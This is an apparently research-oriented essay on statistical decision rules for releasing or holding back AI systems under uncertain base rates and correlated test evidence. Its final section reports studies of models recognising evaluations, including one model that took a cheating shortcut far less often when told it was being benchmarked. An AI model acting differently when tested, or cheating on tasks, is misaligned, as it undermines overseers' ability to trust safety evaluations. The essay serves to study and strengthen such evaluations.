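The researchers estimated the probability that a patient would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They counted bypassing the list unnecessarily as half as bad as following it when no one would accept the kidney within those offers. The threshold was therefore 1/(1 + 0.5), or two-thirds, and a kidney with a lower probability should be offered outside the list order. Two sets of simple rules each produced a 99% confidence interval for the probability. A set of rules could decide a case only if its whole interval lay on one side of the threshold. If neither set could decide, or if they disagreed, the system referred the kidney for individual review.

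Among 21,574 kidneys set aside for testing, both sets of rules led to the same action for 17,121, and only one set led to a decision for another 3,060. The system referred the remaining 1,393, or 6.5%. It also marked 70.1% of the discarded kidneys in the lower-risk group as candidates to be offered out of order.

This method refers a case when a better estimate of the probability could change the decision, so it can miss cases where a closer look at the kidney itself would help. Suppose the data firmly establish that 60% of kidneys of a certain kind would be accepted early. The system sends all kidneys of that kind out of order without a referral, at an expected cost of 0.3 each. A surgeon who could tell which ones would be accepted early would avoid that entire cost.

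The study did not measure whether surgeons can do so. It used a more complex model in place of the reviewers, and that model was right for 81.5% of all the test kidneys. The two simpler models behind the rules were right for 78.8% and 80.1%. The 6.5% figure therefore shows how much work the system would leave for people, but not how much better their decisions would be.

### When the next judge is busy

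A fixed cost for referral also assumes that the next judge has time for the case. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study platforms that use a machine-learning system to filter posts and send some to human reviewers. In the standard model, each referral has a fixed cost and the reviewer's answer arrives immediately. In practice, posts wait in a queue, and in the meantime harmful ones may stay online and harmless ones may stay hidden. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers a language model that can pass questions to a limited number of experts, and likewise makes the cost of referral depend on the state of the queue.

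A developer can allow for this by raising R as the queue grows. In the example with L = 10,000, if a backlog raises R from 0.2 to 0.99, the referral range shrinks from 0.002%–80% to 0.0099%–1%. The developer should then immediately restrict a system with one flag, but still refer a system with a single pass, whose probability of danger is almost exactly at the action probability. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a limit on the share of cases referred is equivalent to some penalty per referral. A developer with a fixed number of reviewers can therefore raise R until the reviewers can keep up.

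Congestion also slows learning. Lykouris and Weng point out that reviewers see only the posts that the system sends them, so their answers are a biased sample, and a backlog delays those answers. If an AI developer's reviewers see only flagged systems, they can correct false alarms but will never find the dangerous systems that passed. Sending them a random sample of the systems that passed would reveal some of these misses, though it would look wasteful to anyone who counted only the reviewer time each referral takes.

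## Choosing a threshold when the prior is disputed

The thresholds so far have all used a single base rate. Suppose two reviewers of an AI system disagree about that rate. The optimist thinks 1 in 1,000 systems of this kind is dangerous, and the pessimist thinks 1 in 10 is. They agree that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm (L = 100) and that correct decisions incur no loss. They also agree that the test's scores for safe and dangerous systems follow two bell curves two standard deviations apart (d′ = 2).

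The system scores 0.3. A safe system is about four times as likely as a dangerous one to get this score, so it is mild evidence of safety. The optimist's best cutoff is 2.15 and the pessimist's is −0.20. The optimist would therefore release the system and the pessimist would hold it back, although neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

### What a wrong prior costs

Once a developer chooses a cutoff, the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F no longer change. If each false alarm costs 1, the expected cost per system is

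F + π·[L·(1 − H) − F]

where π is the true base rate. On a graph of cost against base rate, this is a straight line. It runs from F, when no system is dangerous, to L·(1 − H), when every system is.

*Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing* (Varshney and Varshney, 2008) compares such lines with the lowest cost achievable by a developer who knew the true base rate. Plotted against the base rate, that lowest cost forms a concave arch. It is zero at both ends, because a developer who knows that all systems are safe, or that all are dangerous, needs no test. It is concave because at every base rate it equals the lowest of the straight lines, so it can only bend downward. The line for each cutoff touches the arch at the base rate for which that cutoff is best and lies above it everywhere else. The gap between the line and the arch is the extra cost of using the wrong prior.

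Small mistakes about the base rate add little to the expected cost, because a line stays close to the arch near the point where they touch. If the true base rate is 1% and the developer assumes 2%, the expected cost is 9% higher than necessary. If the developer assumes 10%, it is 86% higher.

Using the pessimist's cutoff when the optimist is right raises the cost per system from a minimum of 0.07 to 0.58, while using the optimist's cutoff when the pessimist is right raises it from a minimum of 0.66 to 5.61. Both mistakes multiply the cost by a little over eight, but underestimating the danger adds almost ten times as much cost as overestimating it.

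### Preparing for the worst base rate

A developer who refuses to assume anything about the base rate can choose the cutoff whose highest possible expected cost is lowest. This is the minimax rule. A straight line is always highest at one of its ends, so the worst case is the larger of F and L·(1 − H). Lowering the cutoff raises F and reduces L·(1 − H). The larger of the two is therefore as small as possible when they are equal:

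F = L·(1 − H)

The line is then flat, so the expected cost is the same at every base rate. A flat line touches the arch at the arch's peak. As Schniter (2002) explains in *Minimax Risk and Rule*, the minimax rule is therefore the ordinary expected-cost rule applied to the least favourable prior, the base rate at which the best rule's expected cost is highest.

With d′ = 2 and L = 100, the expected cost is the same for dangerous and safe systems at a cutoff of −0.47. The hit rate is 99.3%, the false-alarm rate is 68% and the expected cost is 0.68 per system. The least favourable prior, the base rate at which the lowest achievable expected cost is greatest, is about 16%. The lowest achievable cost falls at higher base rates because the developer holds back nearly everything and has fewer safe systems to hold back by mistake. It also falls at lower base rates because there are fewer dangerous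 systems to miss.

The minimax rule sets its cutoff as if 16% of systems were dangerous, a figure neither reviewer believes. If the optimist is right, the rule's expected loss is more than nine times that of the optimist's own rule and nearly seven times that of releasing every system without a test. The developer accepts this higher loss to guard against base rates that both reviewers reject.

*Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions* (Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro, 2007) gives the example of a company that minimizes its greatest possible loss from a marketing campaign and may end up assuming it has no potential customers.

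The minimax rule can be just as unhelpful for AI if delaying a dangerous system also has a cost. Suppose holding back any system costs 1, whether it is dangerous or safe, and a miss costs 101. The cost ratio L is still 100, so the ordinary rule doesn't change. But holding everything back costs 1 at every base rate, and any other policy would cost more than 1 if all systems were dangerous. The minimax rule is therefore to ignore the test and hold back every system.

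Another difficulty is that a test with only a few possible results may have no cutoff at which F equals L·(1 − H). Schniter notes that the minimax rule may then require a random choice. The flag-or-pass test in the running example has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the developer would follow the test 9% of the time and hold the system back regardless of the result the other 91%. This guarantees an expected cost of 0.91, slightly better than the cost of 1 from holding everything back when no system is dangerous. The random choice would be hard to justify to a company whose safe system passed the test but was held back by chance.

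### When the prior lies in a range

People who can't agree on a base rate may still agree on limits for it. Statisticians call the set of priors they are willing to consider Γ, and the rule that minimizes the highest expected cost within that set Γ-minimax. The tutorial chapter *Γ-Minimax* places this approach between relying on one prior and preparing for every possible prior.

In the example, the developer uses the base rate at which the arch is highest within the agreed range. The arch rises until 16%, so for a range of 0.1% to 10% the developer uses 10%. The developer therefore adopts the pessimist's cutoff and holds the system back.

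If the disputed range is 20% to 50%, all of it lies beyond the top of the arch, so the worst case is its lower end. The cutoff for a base rate of 20% is −0.61, which catches 99.5% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 73% of safe ones. At that base rate, false alarms account for 0.58 of the expected cost and misses for 0.09. If half of all systems were dangerous, misses would cost more with the same cutoff, but there would be so many fewer safe systems to hold back that the total would fall from 0.67 to 0.59. Preparing for the worst case here therefore means assuming that fewer systems are dangerous and using a more lenient cutoff than the −1.30 that suits a base rate of 50%.

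This result depends on assuming that justified delays cost nothing. If they cost as much as unjustified ones, the lowest possible cost keeps rising as the base rate rises to 100%, so Γ-minimax always uses the threshold that is best for the upper end of the range. L is the same under both assumptions, so a developer who knew the base rate would not need to choose between them, but the choice can matter a great deal for Γ-minimax.

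The ends of the range also need a defence. Lowering the bottom end from 0.1% to one in a million would not change the decision in the example, but lowering the top end from 10% to 3% would reverse it. The reviewer with the highest credible estimate therefore decides the outcome, so much of the argument will be about which estimates are credible. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* proposes a softer boundary for a related problem. Analysts start with a benchmark prior, consider all priors within a chosen distance of it, and must defend their choice of distance.

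### Minimizing regret

Some of the worst-case cost is unavoidable, so a developer may care more about how much a wrong prior adds, which is the gap between the line and the arch. Decision theorists call this gap regret, and the minimax-regret rule minimizes its largest possible value.

*Optimal Grouping for Group Minimax Hypothesis Testing* (Varshney and Varshney, 2013) shows how to find that rule when the prior lies in a range. The gap is always largest at one end of the range. Moving the cutoff to shrink the gap at one end widens it at the other, so the best cutoff makes the two gaps equal. On the graph, this cutoff corresponds to the line that touches the arch and runs parallel to the straight line joining the arch's points at the two ends of the range.

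For a range of 0.1% to 10%, the developer should act as if the base rate were 2.8%, which gives a cutoff of 0.47. The regret is then 0.25 per system whichever reviewer is right. The Γ-minimax rule has no regret if the pessimist is right but a regret of 0.51 if the optimist is. Minimizing regret instead raises the expected cost from 0.66 to 0.91 if the pessimist is right. The system that scored 0.3 falls below the new cutoff, so the developer releases it.

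Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues show that when the base rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, minimax and minimax regret give the same rule if all correct decisions cost the same. The rules differ when justified delays are costly. A developer who minimizes the highest cost then holds everything back, as above, while one who minimizes the highest regret still uses the cutoff of −0.47, because regret excludes the cost of delays that the developer should accept anyway.

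Even rough agreement about the base rate can greatly reduce the largest regret. Varshney and Varshney's earlier paper considers a referee who cannot remember how often each player commits fouls and instead sorts players into a few levels of dirtiness. Their 2013 paper shows how to choose such categories to minimize the largest regret. In the present example, two categories would divide at a base rate of about 5%, and the developer should treat any rate below that as 1.4% and any rate above it as 30%. If reviewers can agree only on whether the base rate for a kind of system is above or below 5%, the largest regret falls from 0.68 to 0.20.

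The developer in these calculations chooses a cutoff before seeing any score. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) shows that minimizing the largest regret after seeing the evidence can lead to a different decision, and it does here. After the score of 0.3, the optimist puts the probability of danger at 0.025% and the pessimist at 2.7%. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) explains that when only a range for the probability is known, comparing the middle of the range with the action probability minimizes the largest regret. The middle is 1.3% and the action probability is just under 1%, so the developer should hold the system back.

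The same principle therefore leads the developer to release the system if applied before the test and to hold it back if applied afterwards. Before the test, the developer takes each base rate in turn and averages its consequences over all possible scores, whereas afterwards only the consequences for the observed score count. With a single prior, the two calculations always agree. A regulator who wants to minimize regret over a range of priors should announce in advance whether the principle will be applied before or after the test, because otherwise a company could ask for whichever favoured its product.

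Dominitz and Manski's rule also assumes that everyone receives the same treatment. A planner who can treat similar cases differently minimizes the largest possible regret by giving some one treatment and the rest the other. Here the developer would hold back about 63% of systems with this score. That might suit a regulator judging hundreds of small applications, but it makes little sense for one powerful model, and releasing that model to 37% of users might not remove 63% of the danger.

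### Averaging the reviewers' probabilities

None of the rules so far depends on how plausible each base rate is. If the developer thinks the optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right, it can average their base rates, which gives 5.05%. The cost of a fixed cutoff is linear in the base rate, so its average cost over the two opinions equals its cost at the average base rate. The best cutoff for 5.05%, which is 0.16, therefore has the lowest average cost. The system scored 0.3, so the developer holds it back.

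The decision depends on the weights, which someone has to defend. The developer would release the system if the pessimist's weight were below about 38%. Reviewers who know that their numbers will be averaged also have a reason to exaggerate. The pessimist could double the average by claiming a base rate of 20%, while the optimist could reduce it only to 5%, even by claiming zero.

The weights should also change as evidence arrives. By Bayes' rule, the developer multiplies each reviewer's weight by the probability the reviewer gave to the outcome, then rescales the weights so they add to 1. Suppose 20 similar systems all turn out to be safe. The optimist gave this a 98% chance and the pessimist a 12% chance. The pessimist's weight falls from 50% to 11%, and the average base rate falls from 5.05% to 1.2%.

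A single test result can shift the weights too. Suppose another system scores 3, a score about 55 times as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one. The optimist now puts the probability of danger at 5% and the pessimist at 86%. Averaging these with the original weights gives 46%. But the pessimist considered high scores more likely than the optimist did, so the pessimist's weight should rise to 86%, which raises the average to 74%. With L = 100, the developer should hold the system back either way. If the two errors were equally bad, keeping the original weights would lead the developer to release it by mistake.

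The developer can avoid this error by averaging the base rates before the test and updating once. Another solution is to average the logarithms of the reviewers' odds. A likelihood ratio multiplies both reviewers' odds by the same factor, so averaging before or after the evidence gives the same result. But in the example, this method gives a base rate of only about 1%, which leads to a cutoff of 0.97 and a decision to release, the opposite of the decision reached by averaging the base rates. It also does not minimize the average of the two expected costs.

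### Reporting where the decision flips

A tester can leave the base rate to others and report the value at which the decision would change. Treating the system as dangerous is justified when L·O·Λ exceeds 1, so the flip-point prior is

π* = 1/(1 + L·Λ)

For the score of 0.3, the flip point is 3.9%. Anyone deciding whether to release this system should hold it back if they think more than 3.9% of such systems are dangerous, and release it if they think fewer are. The flip point would be about 1% for a score of 1 and about 0.14% for a score of 2.

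The reviewers then need to settle only whether the probability that the system is dangerous is above the threshold. Dominitz and Manski point out that doctors can choose the best treatment without knowing the exact probability of illness, as long as they know which side of the threshold it is on. One American guideline suggests that doctors consider preventive medication when a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66%. Two doctors who put a patient's risk at 3% and 5% would both consider medication under this guideline.

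The optimist's and the pessimist's base rates are on opposite sides of the 3.9% flip point, so they still disagree, but they can use it to decide what to investigate, such as whether past systems of this kind were dangerous more often than about 1 time in 25. Reviewers should write down their base rates before they see the flip point, because otherwise someone who wants the system released can choose a number below it.

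The flip point also depends on the cost ratio, L, and would be 0.4% instead of 3.9% if L were 1,000. When people dispute both L and the prior odds, O, a tester can report the value of L·O at which the decision changes. This value is 1/Λ, or about 4 for this score. Someone who thinks danger is common and misses are moderately bad may reach the same decision as someone who thinks danger is rare and misses are terrible.

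The table compares the methods in the example. Each false alarm costs 1, and the last two columns give the expected cost per system.

| Method | Base rate used | Cutoff | Decision at 0.3 | Cost if optimist is right | Cost if pessimist is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist's prior | 0.1% | 2.15 | Release | 0.07 | 5.61 |
| Average of log odds | 1.0% | 0.97 | Release | 0.18 | 1.67 |
| Minimax regret, before the test | 2.8% | 0.47 | Release | 0.33 | 0.91 |
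| Average of base rates | 5.05% | 0.16 | Hold back | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Γ-minimax, or pessimist's prior | 10% | −0.20 | Hold back | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Minimax | 16% | −0.47 | Hold back | 0.68 | 0.68 |

A developer who can justify weights for the reviewers' base rates should set the threshold from their weighted average, which minimizes expected cost under those weights. Without such weights, minimax regret over a defensible range of base rates at least limits the added expected cost of siding with the wrong reviewer. Plain minimax is hard to recommend here because it ignores base rates, so its cutoff would be the same if both reviewers thought danger was a hundred times rarer.

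### When the likelihoods are uncertain too

The reviewers have so far assumed that the bell curves are correct. In practice the likelihood ratio is also uncertain, especially for extreme scores. The statistician Peter Huber addressed this problem in 1965, as Gül (2026) recounts in *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*. Huber assumed that a small share of observations in each state could come from any distribution. He then found the pair of distributions, one for each state, that is hardest to tell apart within those limits. The likelihood-ratio test for that pair gives the best protection against the worst case.

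For this test, the investigator calculates the usual likelihood ratio for each observation, then replaces any value above an upper limit or below a lower one with that limit. If 1% of the scores in each state could come from any distribution and d′ = 2, the limits are about 19 and 1/19. A score of 5 would ordinarily favour danger by almost 3,000 to 1, but the investigator counts it as 19 to 1. Such a score is so rare under either bell curve that it may well be a recording error or a kind of behaviour nobody modelled.

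For a single score, the limits on the likelihood ratio change the decision only when the threshold lies outside them. A reviewer who thinks that 20% of systems are dangerous needs evidence that favours safety by 25 to 1. That ratio is outside the limits, so no single score could persuade the reviewer to release a system. When a tester has many observations, the limits stop one strange result from outweighing all the others.

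Gül extends Huber's results to allow more uncertainty in one state than in the other, for one common measure of how far the true distributions may depart from the assumed ones. This suits AI because developers can test any number of acceptable models but have seen few truly dangerous ones, so the hit rate is usually less certain than the false-alarm rate.

Whether a robust test exists depends on how the investigator describes the uncertainty. For some descriptions, *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test* (Gül, 2026) derives tests that guarantee only how fast errors become rarer as the number of observations grows without limit. That guarantee is of little use to someone with five test results. Huber's limits require a figure for the share of bad data, which is no easier to defend than the ends of a range of priors. His method also assumes that the observations are independent,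 so it offers no protection from a dangerous system that deceives every test in the same way.

### When evidence can settle the disagreement

Evidence multiplies both reviewers' odds by the same likelihood ratio, so the pessimist's odds stay 111 times the optimist's. The reviewers can still agree on what to do. Even the optimist holds a system back if the likelihood ratio is above 10, and even the pessimist releases one if it is below 0.09, so they disagree about the decision only between those values.

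With d′ = 2, about 57% of safe systems and 55% of dangerous ones get scores in the disputed region. Combining four independent runs of the test would raise d′ to 4 and reduce those shares to about 8% and 7%. The region would still cover a 111-fold range of likelihood ratios, but the combined result would usually fall outside it. A better test can therefore help more than arguing about the prior, provided that the extra evidence is independent.

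Test results are sometimes too weak to settle the disagreement. A flag in the running example has a likelihood ratio of 18, so both reviewers would hold the system back. A pass has a ratio of 0.105, just above the pessimist's limit of 0.09, so they would disagree about every system that passed. Two independent passes would bring them to the same decision. But if 1% of dangerous systems are indistinguishable from safe ones, the evidence of safety cannot exceed 100 to 1. A reviewer with L = 100 who starts out thinking that danger is more likely than not could then never justify release. Evidence also cannot change a prior of exactly 0% or 100%.

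More data also doesn't help when the test measures something slightly different from what the reviewers need to know. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues discuss a policy maker who has trial results from one population and must choose a policy for another. The effect in the new population may differ from the measured effect by up to some fixed amount. If the measured effect is closer to zero than that amount, the policy maker could not tell, even from an infinitely large trial, whether the policy would help or harm the new population.

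An AI developer faces the same problem if a model behaves differently in use than in testing. Suppose a model is acceptable if it causes harm in fewer than 3 of every 1,000 tasks, and the rate in testing is 2. If the rate in use could be up to 2 higher or lower, it could be anywhere from 0 to 4. Running a million more test tasks would measure the testing rate more precisely but leave that range almost unchanged. The optimist and the pessimist could keep disagreeing until someone collected evidence from real use or made the tests more like real use.

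## Combining several correlated signs of danger

Earlier calculations with repeated tests assumed that each run was independent, an assumption that rarely holds in real reviews. A developer might give a model five tests for deception and thousands of hostile prompts, then read its written reasoning, but many of the results may repeat the same information. Treating them as independent can make running the tests worse than running none.

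### When likelihood ratios multiply

For two pieces of evidence, the likelihood ratio to compare with the threshold is the joint one:

Λ(E₁, E₂) = P(E₁ and E₂ | dangerous) / P(E₁ and E₂ | safe)

By the definition of conditional probability, the likelihood ratio for E₁ and E₂ together equals Λ(E₁) times a second ratio. The second ratio is the probability of E₂ among dangerous systems that have shown E₁, divided by its probability among safe systems that have shown E₁. If E₁ does not change the probability of E₂ within either group, the second ratio is Λ(E₂), so the likelihood ratios multiply and their logarithms add. Without independence in both groups, the product Λ(E₁)Λ(E₂) is correct only by coincidence.

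In the running example, two independent flags have a joint likelihood ratio of 18 × 18 = 324, which gives a 24% probability of danger. If the second run always repeats the result of the first, the joint ratio stays at 18 and the probability is only 1.8%.

Correlation across all systems does not show whether two signs are independent among dangerous systems and among safe ones. Suppose half the models in a test collection are dangerous, and two runs of the example test are independent within each group. Models that fail the first run fail the second 86% of the time, compared with 48% for the whole collection. The runs are correlated only because dangerous models tend to fail both, so multiplying the likelihood ratios is still correct.

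Two tests can also look independent across a whole collection of models but be dependent within the dangerous and safe groups. Suppose each test flags 70% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, and both tests together flag 45% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. In a collection that is half dangerous, each test flags half the models and both flag a quarter, as if they were independent. Yet the joint likelihood ratio of two flags is 9, while multiplying the separate ratios gives only 5.4. Testers therefore need to check for dependence separately among known dangerous systems and known safe ones, although they may have very few known dangerous systems.

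Related pieces of evidence can have a higher combined likelihood ratio than the product of their separate ratios. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) discusses two witnesses who independently tell the same unusual story. Either might have made a story up, but both would be unlikely to invent the same one.

Something similar could happen with AI systems. Suppose a dangerous model has one of 100 possible secret trigger phrases, and each tester has a 50% chance of finding it. With a safe model, each tester has a 10% chance of reporting one of the 100 phrases by mistake. A report of a particular phrase has a likelihood ratio of 5, so multiplying the ratios for two reports gives 25. But if two testers working separately report the same phrase, the joint ratio is 2,500.

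### Five overlapping indicators

More often, dependence weakens the evidence. The loss is easy to calculate when every indicator gives a normally distributed score. Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, studied groups of observers who must jointly detect a signal, and Hays (1995), in *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection*, sets out their formula for the best possible group. If m indicators have the same d′, and every pair has a correlation of r within each group of systems, the formula becomes

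combined d′ = d′ × √(m / [1 + (m − 1)·r])

Each score's random error has a part that all the indicators share, with variance r, and a separate part, with variance 1 − r. Averaging m scores divides the variance of the separate part by m but leaves the shared part unchanged. The average therefore has variance r + (1 − r)/m, and dividing a single score's d′ by the square root of this variance gives the d′ of the average.

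Five indicators with a d′ of 1 each have a combined d′ of 2.24 if they are independent, but only 1.29 if every pair correlates at 0.5. Adding more indicators averages out the errors specific to each one but not the error they all share, so at that correlation the combined d′ cannot exceed 1/√0.5, or about 1.41.

| Number of indicators | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
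| 2 | 1.41 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.89 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 2.63 | 1.38 | 1.05 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 3.16 | 1.41 | 1.05 |

At a correlation of 0.5, five indicators provide as much information as about 1.7 independent ones, and an unlimited number provide only as much as 2. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studies this limit for estimates with correlated errors and describes the upper bounds as "remarkably low".

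Ignoring the correlation also distorts the likelihood ratio. When each d′ is 1 and the scores add up to S, the correct formula is

ln Λ = (S − m/2) / [1 + (m − 1)·r]

A developer who treats the five indicators as independent leaves out the denominator, which is 3. This makes the logarithm of the likelihood ratio three times too large, so the calculated ratio is the cube of the correct one. If the scores add up to 7.5, the developer gets 148 instead of 5.3. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and L = 100, the threshold is about 10, so the developer holds back a system that should go ahead. The mistake exaggerates evidence of safety by just as much.

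This developer would expect a total cost of about 62,000 per million systems, counting each false alarm as 1 and each correct decision as 0. The actual cost would be about 155,000, more than the 100,000 from releasing every system untested. Allowing for the correlation reduces the cost to about 95,000, so the indicators have some value, but only to someone who knows how much they overlap.

Correlation can be useful when indicators differ in accuracy. Suppose one score has a d′ of 1, and another has a d′ of 0 but a correlation of 0.5 with the first. The second score can't distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones by itself, but the developer can use it to estimate part of the first score's error and subtract it. The combined d′ is 1.15, the same as if the second score had a d′ of 1 and the same correlation. For example, a model's talkativeness might affect its score on a deception test,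 so measuring its talkativeness on harmless tasks would help testers interpret that score.

### Near-duplicate test prompts

The factor 1 + (m − 1)·r also applies to prompts. Testers often write one prompt and then make many variations of it, and a model that resists one variation will probably resist the others. If the prompts come in clusters of m, and results within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, then

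design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ

effective number of prompts = total number of prompts / design effect

Suppose testers write 40 prompts and make 25 versions of each, for a total of 1,000, and the correlation between results for versions of the same prompt, ρ, is 0.2. The design effect is 5.8, so the test is about as informative as 172 independent prompts. If the model resists all 1,000, the testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate on prompts of this kind is below about 1.7%. With 1,000 independent prompts, that bound would be about 0.3%. The testers would also need to take ρ from another test, because they can't estimate it from results that are all the same.

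Adding more variations of the same prompts soon stops helping. Even an unlimited number of versions of the 40 prompts would be worth only 40/0.2 = 200 independent prompts. Writing new prompts adds more information but takes more work.

### Ways to combine the evidence

The joint likelihood ratio is the best score for combining indicators, but it is hard to estimate. Ten yes-or-no indicators have 1,024 possible combinations, so a developer would have to estimate 1,023 probabilities for dangerous systems and another 1,023 for safe ones. The best weighted sum of the scores requires only their averages, variances and correlations, as Myers explains in *Image Quality*. If the scores are normal with the same variances and correlations in both groups, this sum gives the same decisions as the joint likelihood ratio.

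Logistic regression finds a weighted sum directly from cases whose true state is known:

ln(odds of danger) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Logistic regression estimates all the weights together, so two indicators that carry the same information share the weight that one would have had alone. The constant b₀ includes the prior odds in the training cases. If half the training cases are dangerous systems, a developer must subtract 6.9 from b₀ before using the formula where 1 system in 1,000 is dangerous.

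Swets, Dawes and Monahan, in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, review many formulas of this kind, which they call statistical prediction rules. One common way to build a rule is to start with the most informative variable, then keep adding whichever variable contributes most beyond those already chosen. A rule for predicting violence by men who had left a maximum-security hospital in Canada uses 12 variables, chosen from about 50 candidates.

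Another set of rules estimated how far prostate cancer had spread. Using age alone, the area under the ROC curve was 0.58. It rose to 0.74 with a blood test, 0.81 with a biopsy score and 0.86 with features from a scan. Because the area cannot exceed 1, these shrinking gains understate how much the later sources add. For independent, normally distributed indicators, the squares of d′ add. When the areas are converted to d′ on that assumption, each of the three additions was worth about as much as a new independent indicator with a d′ of 0.85 to 0.9. They probably helped so much because a blood test, a biopsy and a scan measure different things.

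The statistical method usually matters less than the evidence. Swets and colleagues report that logistic regression and a classification tree, which sorts cases by a sequence of questions, both reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 in diagnosing heart attacks. But all such methods need enough known cases to estimate the weights, and AI developers may not have enough cases.

A developer with little data may prefer to add up the scores. This ranks systems in the best possible order if the tests are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated. It works less well if some tests are near-copies of each other. Suppose four tests correlate with one another at 0.9 and a fifth is independent of them, each with a d′ of 1. The simple total has a d′ of 1.26, compared with 1.44 for the best weights, because it counts nearly the same information four times.

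Many organizations use even simpler rules, such as holding a system back if any test flags it, or only if every test does. The table applies these rules to three runs of the example test. In the correlated case, all three runs share a single result half the time and are otherwise independent, so every pair has a correlation of 0.5.

| Hold back if | Hit rate, independent | False-alarm rate, independent | Hit rate, correlated | False-alarm rate, correlated |
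|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only run flags | 90% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Any of three flags | 99.9% | 14% | 95% | 10% |
| At least two flag | 97% | 0.7% | 94% | 2.9% |
| All three flag | 73% | 0.01% | 81% | 2.5% |

An "any flag" rule produces fewer misses but more false alarms, while an "all flags" rule does the opposite. The more correlated the runs are, the more both rules perform like a single run. With L = 100 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, requiring at least two flags has the lowest error cost in both cases.

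Unanimous flags are much weaker evidence when the runs are correlated. Three flags have a likelihood ratio of about 5,800 if the runs are independent but only 32 in the correlated case. Two flags and a pass have a ratio of 34 in that case, slightly higher than the ratio for three flags, because a split result shows that the runs were not all repeating one answer.

Gunn and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of police line-ups where guilt and innocence are equally likely at first. Each witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But 1% of line-ups are biased, and in those, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If all the witnesses pick the suspect, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three witnesses and falls as more agree.

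Even a rule that requires every flag can produce mostly false alarms when a condition is rare. Swets and colleagues report that in a company where about 0.3% of employees have HIV, an employee who tests positive on both a screening and a confirmatory test has a 13% chance of being infected.

### When a model recognises the test

Many weak signs of danger can be safer to rely on than one strong sign, as *A defense of Columbo* (2010) argues. In theory, one sign with a likelihood ratio of 10 billion is as strong as ten independent signs with a ratio of 10 each. But if each report has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being mistaken, the strong sign's ratio falls to about 1,000, while the weak signs' combined ratio is still about 9 billion. This advantage depends on the mistakes being independent, and a model that recognises when it is being tested could distort every behavioural result in the same way.

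Many models can recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether records of conversations and tasks came from tests or real use. The area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The experiment measured whether models could tell the difference when asked, not whether they used that ability to change their behaviour.

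*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

A recent model seems to behave differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task and a blatant cue, and peralice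 calls the work very tentative.

Even so, such a change could badly mislead a tester. Suppose a model cheats 34% of the time with real users but 7% of the time in tests, and it does not cheat in 20 test runs. A tester who assumed the model cheats equally often in both settings would think this result was about 4,000 times as likely from a model that never cheats as from one that cheats 34% of the time with users. The correct figure is about 4 times.

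Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted results substantially, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one had opposite effects. If 5% of safe systems misunderstood every test and failed it, the likelihood ratio in favour of danger could not exceed 20, however many tests a system failed.

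How far a regulator should discount a pass depends on how much a system's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, which developers may not report. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's published safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the company's reviewers found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction.

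*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator was stricter with another leading model, declining to issue an assessment because the model so often said it was being tested. In effect, the evaluator treated the results' likelihood ratio as too uncertain to use.

### Why different evidence can be worth more

As with any undetectable group of dangerous systems, models that recognise every test limit how strongly passes can favour safety. Suppose 5% of dangerous systems recognise every behavioural test and act exactly as safe ones do, while the other 95% pass each test independently 10% of the time. Since safe systems pass 95% of the time, the evidence in favour of safety is then:

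| Number of passes | No systems recognise the tests | 5% of dangerous systems recognise every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 90 to 1 | 16.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 857 to 1 | 19.6 to 1 |
| 4 | 8,145 to 1 | 19.9 to 1 |

However many of these tests a system passes, the likelihood ratio in favor of safety cannot exceed 20 to 1. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and L = 30,000, the developer needs a ratio of about 30 to 1 to justify release, so passing these tests is not enough.

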